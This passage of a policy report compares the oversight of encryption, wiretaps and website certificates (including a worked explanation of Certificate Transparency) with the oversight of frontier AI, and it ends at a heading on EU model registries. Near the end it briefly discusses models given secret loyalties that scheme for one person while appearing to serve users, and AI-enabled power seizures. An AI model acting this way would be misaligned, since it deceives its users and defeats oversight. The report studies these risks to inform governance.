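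Confirmed cases of deliberate abuse appear to be much rarer. In a 2013 letter to the Senate, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since 2003, several involving employees who looked up their partners or former partners. The count excludes any misuse that employees managed to hide.

From 2021, the FBI required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which its software had previously included by default, and to get a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more searches. FBI searches about Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. The reforms don't explain the whole drop, because a single investigation into attacks on critical infrastructure accounted for about 1.9 million of the earlier searches. But an internal FBI audit found that the share of searches that followed the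 rules had risen from 82% to 96%. Congress wrote several of the changes into law in 2024, but a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

Section 702 remains in dispute despite the reforms. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, and according to EPIC, an order from the surveillance court is now the only legal document keeping the programme going. EPIC has sued for the release of an opinion in which the court describes "major compliance problems". In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, Goitein (2026) considers reform overdue. All three are critics of the programme, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new problems are as serious as the old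 ones until the government releases the opinion.

Auditors could count the FBI's improper searches because the system recorded searches and someone outside the FBI reviewed them. No comparable figure exists for the Greek wiretaps or Salt Typhoon. A large number of known violations may therefore partly reflect good record-keeping, and a system may have no known violations because nobody checks it.

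### How much the cases prove

We cannot tell from these cases whether wiretap systems fail often or rarely, because they include only the failures that became public. Nobody has counted the systems that have worked for decades without a breach, and CALEA alone covers telephone and broadband carriers across the United States. There may also be undiscovered breaches, since the Greek tapping went on for nine months before anyone noticed.

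The cases also differ in how much the access system contributed to the harm. In Greece, the intruder tapped calls using the function built for lawful wiretaps. An intruder with that much control over an exchange might have managed without it, but would have had to build a way to copy calls. In the Google case, the harm came from keeping a list of targets, which any provider that answers court orders has to do in some form. Salt Typhoon would have been a serious breach even without CALEA, but the information about court orders made it worse.

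The cases show that lawful-access systems can serve people they were never meant for, even in wealthy democracies with capable companies and security services. CALEA's main safeguard, requiring an employee to activate each wiretap, protects against a police officer without an order, but does little against someone who has gained control of the equipment or an official who misuses information after a lawful interception. *Keys Under Doormats* predicted in 2015 that concentrated access would attract attackers, and the later breaches of the carriers and the FBI are consistent with that.

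Police also use wiretaps in a great deal of ordinary work. American judges have authorised between about 2,000 and 4,000 criminal wiretaps a year over the past decade, most often in drug cases, and the federal courts' annual reports record thousands of resulting arrests. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in both 2014 and 2023 that Section 702 had produced valuable intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Masnick's view that officials never offer evidence for the programme's importance. The court figures do not show how many of the arrests depended on CALEA, since police used wiretaps before 1994 and have other ways to investigate, but they make it implausible that the access was useless. A government that abolished this access would lose some cases, and would still have to protect the call records that Salt Typhoon stole.

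## Website certificates: how public logs made central authorities checkable

Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, can expose private communications as thoroughly as a key escrow agent or a wiretap operator can. For years outsiders had no reliable way to see which certificates they were signing. Engineers then built public logs of these certificates, which anyone can inspect and which contain no secret keys or private messages.

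### How a browser decides that a website is genuine

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read it. Encryption doesn't help if the browser has connected to an impostor, so the website also presents a certificate, a file that ties its domain name to a public key. The website proves that the certificate is its own by using the matching private key, which only it holds.

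A certificate authority is an organisation that checks whether an applicant controls a domain name and then signs a certificate for that domain. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, and it warns the user if none of them has signed a site's certificate.

Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so one careless or dishonest authority puts every website at risk. For example, a Dutch authority can sign a certificate for an American search engine that has never dealt with it, and browsers worldwide will accept that certificate.

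An interceptor poses as the website, reads the traffic, and passes it on to the real site. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) explains that the interceptor must either get a trusted authority to issue a false certificate or persuade users to add the interceptor's own authority to the list their browser trusts. An intruder at a Dutch authority obtained false certificates in 2011, and Kazakhstan later tried the second method by telling its citizens to install a state certificate.

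### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a private Dutch authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment containing the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate covering Google's subdomains, and someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August.

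By then an attacker had been using that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google. Many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar had received such requests about this one from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The investigators sampled the other addresses and found that most belonged to privacy tools and relays, so nearly all the victims were probably in Iran. The number of people affected is less certain, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not send these requests.

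The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not tell how many more there were. The intruder had taken over all eight signing servers, where DigiNotar generally kept its activity records, and had tampered with those records. A lack of suspicious entries therefore did not prove that no other false certificates had been issued. Some false certificates might even have matched genuine ones in every respect that mattered for checking them.

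Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that this effectively put DigiNotar's certificate operation out of business. The browser makers had good reason to act, since nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, but they also shut down a supplier that Dutch government services depended on.

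### Kazakhstan's state certificate

In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" on international traffic. It dropped the plan after several organisations sued. Around the same time it asked Mozilla to add a Kazakh state authority to Firefox's list. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and the government might use the certificate for interception.

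On 17 July 2019 the government had internet providers tell customers to install a state certificate on every device. The law didn't require customers to install it, but most of the targeted sites used a setting that stops users from clicking past a browser's security warning. People without the certificate couldn't open those sites when the system intercepted their connections.

Sundara Raman and colleagues measured the interception by connecting to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan and asking for popular sites by name. They found interception on 7% of the servers when they connected from North America and on 24% when they connected from inside the country. Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered interception, including 20 Google services and 7 Facebook-related domains. The researchers think these targets point to surveillance, although the government said the certificate was for security.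 The system ran on and off for 21 days, until 7 August.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Chrome, Firefox and Safari began blocking the certificate later that month. The government called the operation a successful pilot and said it might use the system again. In December 2020 it tried again in the capital with a new certificate. According to MacRumors' *Apple and Other Browser Makers Ban Kazakhstan HTTPS Certificate* (2020), internet providers had to block foreign sites such as Google and Twitter for anyone who had not installed the certificate. In *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*, Erwin and Wilson (2020) announced that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block the new certificate, and that Firefox would reject it even if the user had chosen to install it.

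Interception continued on fewer sites. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, which draws on measurements by volunteers, reports interception of at least 14 domains on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024, with certificates from four authorities.

The browser makers overruled both a government and the users who had followed its instructions. That seems justified here, because those users were under pressure and, according to Mozilla's *"Certificate cannot be trusted" warning in Kazakhstan*, many did not know what the certificate was for. But the browser makers used the same power that had closed DigiNotar, and no court or regulator had a part in either decision.

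### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union limited that power in its 2024 digital identity regulation. The regulation covers "qualified" website certificates, which name the company or person behind a site. Government-supervised providers issue them, and each member state publishes a list of approved providers.

Article 45 requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity, and it forbids mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take precautions against a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must report these concerns to the European Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's status, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

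The EU says the certificates are meant to let people know with confidence who they are dealing with online, and websites can choose whether to use them. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said that browsers must recognise the certificates only to display the owner's identity. In its view, Article 45 does not restrict browsers' security policies or how they set up encrypted connections.

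There is also a case for public control. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) points out that browser makers and certificate authorities lead the governance of web certificates outside any specific regulatory framework, and that their decisions can conflict with those of European regulators. The blog post *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web* notes that Mozilla had stopped trusting the French authority Certinomis while it remained on the EU's list. Of the 146 certificates then listed for EU-approved providers, 115 were on at least one of the main software makers' lists, and between 57 and 80 were missing from one or more.

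By 8 November 2023, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against the law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). In the text published in FIfF's *Open Letter regarding the eIDAS Regulation* (2023), the signatories warned that any member state could designate keys that browsers had to trust, and that browsers could withdraw this trust only with the government's permission. They warned that a single state could then intercept the web traffic of any EU citizen. They also objected that the law set a maximum for security checks instead of a minimum. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) likewise warned that Article 45 could hold back web security for decades.

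Under the Commission's reading, a browser could refuse to use a state's certificate for encryption and still display the name in it, which would meet the objection about interception. The regulation's preamble supports this reading, but a preamble only helps to interpret a law, and the ban on extra requirements is in the article itself. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a campaign against the text, reports that a trade group whose members sell these certificates took the opposite view. The group claimed that browsers would need permission from ETSI, a European standards body, to apply checks such as public logging. If the group is right, a browser could not insist that a state's certificates appear in a public log.

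*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which applies from 6 January 2027, repeats that browser makers are free to decide how to secure web traffic. It also allows a provider to bind an identity certificate to an ordinary one. A browser could then apply its usual rules to the ordinary certificate and use the identity certificate only for the owner's name. This looks like a workable compromise, though it leaves the wording of Article 45 unchanged. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wants the EU to require public logging of qualified certificates once a European logging system and standards exist. It cites Fina, a Croatian certificate authority whose problematic certificates were discovered through the existing logs.

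### How Certificate Transparency works

At DigiNotar, the only record of what the authority had signed was on machines that the intruder controlled. Under Certificate Transparency, other parties also keep a record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes append-only logs, which are public records whose operators can add entries but cannot remove or alter them unnoticed. Most logs in use follow an earlier version of the standard or a newer design, but they use the same kind of proof to reveal such changes.

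Before issuing a certificate, the authority typically sends an advance copy to more than one log. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a receipt that commits the operator to adding the copy to the log. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate. Chrome and Apple's software reject a public authority's certificates if they lack receipts from approved logs, so few websites would buy certificates from an authority that skips this step.

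The logs rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short, fixed-length string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32-byte fingerprints.

A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one. In a log of four certificates, C1 to C4, the operator first hashes each certificate to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. Finally it hashes ab and cd together to get abcd, called the root:

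```
            abcd
           /    \
         ab      cd
        /  \    /  \
       a    b  c    d
       |    |  |    |
      C1   C2  C3   C4
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. Any change to a certificate would change every fingerprint above it, including the root. (The operator also adds a different prefix when hashing certificates and when hashing pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of fingerprints as a certificate.)

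An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. Someone who has C3 can check that it is there without seeing any other certificate, using only d and ab from the operator. They hash C3 to get c, combine c with d to get cd, and combine ab with cd. If the result matches the signed root, C3 is in the log.

A log with four entries needs a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, therefore needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 960 bytes, while the fingerprints of all the entries would take up about 34 gigabytes.

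A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the operator adds C5 and C6, whose fingerprints combine to give ef. The new root is the hash of abcd and ef. Someone who saved the old root needs only ef to confirm that the new tree contains the old one. If the operator had replaced C2, the left half of the new tree would no longer produce abcd, and the check would fail. The proof is a little longer when the old log does not fill a complete branch of the tree, but for a log of 2^30 entries it contains at most 31 hashes.

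These proofs show that the records are intact, but they don't show whether a certificate is legitimate. Monitors check for false certificates by downloading new entries and looking for any that the domain's owner did not request. SSLMate, a monitoring company, follows all the active logs on Apple's and Chrome's lists and alerts both companies when a log malfunctions. A website owner who finds a false certificate can ask the authority to revoke it or ask browser makers to remove the authority. Under these rules, the false Google certificate from DigiNotar would either have appeared in a public log, where Google could have found it, or been rejected by any browser that required a receipt.

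### When a log operator cheats

An operator might issue a receipt and then leave the certificate out of the log. Anyone who has the receipt can ask for an inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot provide one, the signed receipt is evidence against it. If an operator deletes or alters an old entry, anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change with a consistency check.

An operator is harder to catch if it keeps two versions of the log, showing its victims the one with the false certificate and everyone else the one without it. Each version can pass every inclusion and consistency check, so people can detect the deception only if those who have seen different versions compare the roots. Two different signed roots for a log of the same size would prove that the operator had cheated.

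Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave methods of comparing roots to other work. Asking for receipts from more than one log reduces the risk, because an attacker would need several operators to cooperate. Google also checks that a log is "consistent from every point of view" before Chrome accepts it.

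### What a log cannot refuse

A log makes bad certificates visible, but its operator does not judge whether a website or its owner deserves a certificate. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log. To keep out spam, the log requires each one to trace back to an authority it accepts. The operator can also reject certificates for other reasons, such as expiry, but an authority that one log rejects can use another.

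Unlike Clipper's key databases or a telephone company's wiretap records, the logs also hold little that an attacker could exploit. A website already shows its certificate to every visitor. The logs do reduce privacy somewhat, since a company that gets a certificate for an unannounced product may reveal the product's name. But nobody can use a copy of the log to read messages or impersonate a website. The design appeals to people who propose public logs of AI audit decisions because it separates the job of exposing decisions from the power to grant permission.

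But a log cannot prevent harm by itself. A false certificate may work until a monitor notices it and someone acts, and an attacker may need only a few hours. The logs also do nothing about certificates that users install by hand, so they would not have stopped Kazakhstan.

### Who enforces the rules

Authorities submit certificates to the logs because browser makers would otherwise reject them. Browser makers also decide which logs they accept. In its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google reserves the right to include logs at its "sole discretion" and to remove them "at any time, and for any reason". Other companies' applications also use Chrome's list to enforce logging, and DeBlasio (2026) discusses changes for them in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*.

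Browser makers have also acted against large authorities. In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the biggest authorities, after it had repeatedly issued them improperly. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, citing a pattern of compliance failures, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Chrome used the dates on log receipts to tell Entrust's old certificates from its new ones, so existing customers had more time to switch than DigiNotar's had.

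Each major browser maker can in effect veto a certificate authority. A website needs to work for nearly all its visitors, so few would buy a certificate that failed in Chrome, even if Firefox and Safari accepted it. A veto harms websites much less, because they can get a certificate from another authority. Public logs give browser makers better evidence for removing an authority and let outsiders judge whether a removal was fair, but they do not require a browser maker to produce evidence or hear an appeal.

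The logs themselves are in few hands. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, tracked which logs' receipts authorities put in their certificates. In April 2026 most authorities relied mainly on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and only Let's Encrypt, a free non-profit authority, appeared to spread its certificates evenly among the available logs:

| Authority | Logs it mainly used in April 2026 |
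|---|---|
| Sectigo | Google, Sectigo |
| DigiCert | Google, DigiCert |
| GoDaddy | Google, DigiCert, Cloudflare |
| Let's Encrypt | Spread evenly among usable logs |

DigiCert and Sectigo, which bought the businesses of the two removed authorities, therefore log many of their own certificates. Google makes the most widely used browser, decides which logs it accepts, runs some of the most heavily used logs and is also a certificate authority. Holding all these roles is less dangerous than it would be in a system that stored secrets, because monitors can check Google's logs like any others. But if Google shut down its logs or a serious fault took them offline, many authorities would have to change their logging arrangements quickly.

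Part of this concentration is left over from an old Chrome rule that required a receipt from at least one Google log. In 2026, Google's own authority was still using submission software that did not fully reflect the rule's removal. Sectigo chose its logs from a fixed list that staff updated by hand. Engineers at both companies said they were working on replacements.

New operators are also joining. Since April 2025 Chrome has considered logs with a newer design, called static logs. DeBlasio (2025) noted in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* that only one operator had applied to run them at that point. By April 2026 Let's Encrypt was using static logs run by Geomys and IPng as well as its own, and eight log operators in all were mentioned in the discussion of Valsorda's figures. Most static logs run on one of two software packages, Sunlight and TesseraCT (Suvorov, 2026, *Static CT Logs*). Google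 wrote TesseraCT, so even an independent operator may depend on Google's code as well as its approval.

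## Where the comparison between encryption and AI holds and where it fails

Key escrow, wiretaps and website certificates all concern access to people's communications, whereas AI oversight concerns how a company builds a product and what the product can do. The history of those earlier systems is therefore a guide to AI oversight only where AI oversight shares the properties that caused their problems.

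| Property | Encryption and telephone networks | Frontier AI | Effect on the worry about concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer holds | Keys or live access to millions of people's messages | Evidence about a few companies, sometimes including weights | Weaker, unless the overseer keeps copies |
| Effect of access on the product | Makes it less secure for every user | Leaves the model unchanged | Weaker |
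| Number of organisations to control | Hundreds of thousands of software developers | A handful of leading developers | Stronger |
| Ease of copying | Anyone can copy and run the program | Training needs scarce chips, but a finished model is a file | Stronger for models on a company's servers, weaker for published ones |
| Secrecy | The target must not know | The developer can know and object | Weaker |
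| Telling good uses from bad | Very hard | Very hard | About the same |

### What an auditor holds

An AI auditor doesn't need anything like Clipper's key databases and can often work from test results, company records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could view the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. If an auditor works this way, someone who broke into its office could steal notes and reports but not the models.

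This advantage shrinks as audits become more demanding. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret tampering with models, calls for auditors to examine training data and weights. An audit thorough enough to catch a dishonest developer may therefore need access to what a spy would most like to steal. Stealing a model's weights could also do more damage than stealing a Clipper key, which opened only one device.

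Users' conversations with chatbots are the closest match to escrowed messages. According to *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024), people in disputes over encryption have repeatedly worried about large-scale abuse that is hard to detect. If an AI assistant can read a person's encrypted messages to help them, someone else could use the same access to track that person. Giving an auditor permanent access to chatbot conversations would create a similar risk, but most questions about how a developer trained a model can be answered without it.

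### Fewer companies to watch, and fewer to pressure

*Keys Under Doormats* warned that a rule requiring access to encrypted data would apply to hundreds of thousands of developers. By contrast, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers three American companies clearly ahead in AI: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under such rules, auditors could leave most programmers and small firms alone.

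But the small number of companies also makes a veto easier to use. An official who wanted to suppress strong encryption in the 1990s had to contend with competent programmers all over the world, whereas an official who wants to delay a frontier model can call one company. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. A company that needs the government's goodwill may agree to this even if no law requires it.

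### Chips, servers and files

Michael Aaron Cody draws the parallel with encryption most directly in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay he wrote just after the US government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. He recalls that officials in the 1990s classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. Cody also cites a later failure. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, introduced controls on software for breaking into computers. The definitions were so vague that they covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its own proposed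 rule.

Cody also responds to the objection that export controls on chips have worked. He accepts that limits on advanced chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but he argues that governments can't control models as they can chips. Chips are heavy, few companies make them, and smugglers can't secretly move them in bulk, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds.

The distinction is sound, but a large model is harder to copy and use than an encryption program. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes and take about 37 minutes to download over a very fast connection of 10 gigabits per second. The recipient also needs enough AI chips to run it, whereas Zimmermann's program ran on a home computer.

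Cody's division into chips and files also leaves out how most people use frontier models, which is by sending requests to the developer's servers. These users never have the file, so a government can cut them off by ordering the developer to stop serving them. The June order took both models offline worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Cold War export controls restricted machines and blueprints, whereas this order restricted access to a running service.

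They find a closer parallel in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. The failure of the 1990s encryption controls is therefore a poor guide to how much power a government has over a model that runs on a company's servers. Cody is more persuasive in arguing that the June order did little for security, even though it stopped a company. It left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, which he considers broadly comparable at finding software flaws.

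Others doubt that even chips are a dependable control point. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports widespread smuggling and notes that developers can also improve models through better algorithms. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". On OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

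Those figures show popularity, which depends on price as well as ability. A joint test by British and American government evaluators, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, is better evidence about ability. The strongest closed models completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts, after the evaluators turned off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten, so the best closed models evidently still had a substantial lead.

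Any control based on compute also weakens with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need about one twenty-third as much after three years. But the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. An authority that watches only the largest clusters could therefore keep track of the newest models but miss developers reproducing older abilities on smaller clusters.

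The authority might respond by lowering its threshold. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which its developer trained on 384 chips over 60 days. At the lowest price they quote, those roughly 553,000 chip-hours would cost about $800,000. A threshold low enough to cover such a project would also cover universities and small companies. The ease of copying therefore makes a narrow control less effective but gives officials a reason to seek a broader one. Masnick (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and that most of the AI industry opposed the idea.

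In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and found that physical assets are much easier to govern than non-physical ones. He thinks governance like that of nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. He advises caution about copying the governance of encryption. In a newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. Both views can be right about the same model at different times, because a new ability may need a vast data centre at first and far less hardware a few years later.

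### Secrecy and mixed uses

Unlike a wiretap, an audit can work even when its target knows about it, though auditors may need to keep some test questions secret so that the company cannot prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, and the public to see at least a summary of the findings. A developer that knows what an auditor has decided, and why, can complain to a court or a newspaper, which makes hidden abuse much less likely than in Britain's dispute with Apple.

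Governments can choose to give up this advantage. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, which also compares AI controls with those on cryptography, says it is almost impossible for outsiders to know whether Anthropic or the government was right in June.

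Regulators of both technologies also struggle to separate good uses from bad. Encryption protects a criminal's messages as well as a bank's, and both a program's owner and an attacker can ask an AI model to find the program's flaws. A company can check who its customers are and watch for suspicious use, so Cody goes too far in arguing that no law can separate uses that are technically the same. But a vague rule does give officials wide discretion, as the Wassenaar controls did.

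The disputes over encryption and AI now overlap. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites reports that the National Security Agency, which developed Clipper, is considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. Castro argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

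### The argument that licensing concentrates power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that people can always use a general-purpose model to do harm, as they can a computer or a pen, so a regulator who insists on guaranteed safety must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service. But people inside the developer would still have the full model, and if AI becomes extremely powerful, so will they. Others will then try to steal the model or get a job that gives them access to it. Howard thinks a licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world", because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology on the planet.

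Howard also expects licensing to fail at its purpose. Thieves can copy weights, and he argued that volunteers could train models together by linking their home computers, so effective enforcement would require surveillance of personal machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) partly answers this objection by proposing to apply compute rules only at industrial scale and build in privacy protections. Training on home computers also looks less likely to reach the frontier now that, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, a typical frontier cluster has 100,000 AI chips and costs three to five billion dollars.

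In a 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would favour the companies that already lead. If thousands of applications relied on the same few models, one security flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one model might be rejected everywhere. A few developers would also gain influence over acceptable speech and public opinion. The claims that nobody can enforce a licence and that licences would stifle competition are in some tension, but both could be true if honest small firms obeyed the rule while criminals and foreign governments ignored it.

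In their newer essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object most to interventions that restrict an activity before anyone has shown harm, burden companies for what others might do, and bypass the normal legislative process. They fear that restrictions would escalate, because a government that wanted to keep an AI capability scarce would have to restrict open models, then ordinary access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by paying people to find software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help wherever an attack comes from.

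The civil liberties argument concerns political abuse. Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free speech protections regardless.

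In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes proposals for the government to own AI companies or take a share of their profits, because officials would then decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. His argument against public ownership is strong, but it gives little reason to oppose audits, since he accepts generally applicable regulation.

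### The argument that unaudited developers concentrate power

The opposing view is that power is already dangerously concentrated inside the leading companies, and that oversight is a way to limit it. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups that anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group with exclusive control of the best systems, such as the leaders of a company or government, might no longer need those soldiers and officials.

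Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves that person's interests while appearing to serve its users. In the most sophisticated form, the model would scheme for that person across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to do this, but may gain them soon. Customers would struggle to discover a secret loyalty by using the product, and the company's leaders might be responsible for it.

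Voluntary promises are a weak defence against this. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting because a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. It says the $15 million budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is too small for reliable and systematic assessment. It also attributes "opaque and ad hoc" decisions, such as the June order, to the lack of a settled process. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) likewise argues that a government with no trusted way to evaluate models resorts to emergency controls and private pressure, which give officials more arbitrary power than they would have with oversight in place.

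This position requires more than auditors can yet do. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance infeasible for now, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the developer. A government auditor would also offer little protection against a model that was secretly loyal to that government. This is a good reason to have private auditors too, with rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they have examined.

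The two camps disagree less about audits than about vetoes. Howard accepts advance checks for some AI systems that connect to sensitive infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing and transparency among the measures that both sides support, and they count voluntary pre-release testing among the milder forms of government intervention. The Center for American Progress would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, but would require disclosure, guarantee access to the courts and let Congress override the restriction. In *Locked Down*, Leicht regards government security controls on AI as inevitable and wants to divide power over them among civilian and intelligence agencies, the legislature and outside bodies.

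The history of encryption supports Howard's fear of a veto more than it supports opposition to audits. But it can't settle whether a veto is ever justified, because publishing an encryption program never risked helping someone make a biological weapon. Howard's case for waiting relied partly on a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043, and AI progress since then has made that forecast very hard to defend.

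### Lessons that AI oversight could confirm or refute

Several lessons from the earlier systems do not depend on the differences between encryption and AI. Researchers could test them as AI oversight develops:

1. **Overseers that keep copies of weights or user conversations will suffer more damaging thefts than those that examine them at the developer's offices.** Escrow's critics predicted this kind of risk, and the breach of the FBI's wiretap network fits it. Similar losses in both groups would count against the claim.

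2. **Within five years of taking effect, most laws that require frontier developers to report information will cover more developers or make some benefit depend on reporting.** CALEA grew to cover broadband in about a decade. The claim fails if most such laws keep their original scope and consequences.

3. **Approvers who answer to the same head of government will almost never block a decision that this person wants.** Clipper's two escrow agents were both in the executive branch. A public record of regular refusals would refute the claim.

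4. **Developers that receive secret orders will wait longer for a court to rule on them than developers that receive published ones.** Apple has waited almost two years. Researchers could compare the time from each order to the first ruling on whether it was lawful.

5. **When outsiders begin to review how overseers use their access, recorded violations will rise at first, and the share of improper uses will later fall.** The FBI's searches suggest this pattern. If the share stays the same after several years of review, then review alone is not enough.

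6. **An order against a single model will lose most of its security benefit within a year, because another developer will offer similar abilities.** Evaluators could check by running the same tests on unrestricted models every few months. A gap that regularly lasted longer would strengthen the case for such orders.

7. **Published audit findings will change developers' behaviour only where a customer, insurer or regulator acts on them.** Certificate logs work because browsers reject certificates without receipts. Developers that fixed serious problems without any such pressure would be evidence against the claim.

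## Registries of AI models: when a list becomes a permit

A registry of AI models can work like an electoral roll, which is only a list but prevents anyone missing from it from voting. How much power a registry has depends most on what happens to a model that is missing or that an official removes. It also depends on which models must be registered, what developers have to file, who reads the filings and how much the public sees. The European Union, China and three American states have settled these points in very different ways.

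### The European Union: notice first, with a power to recall

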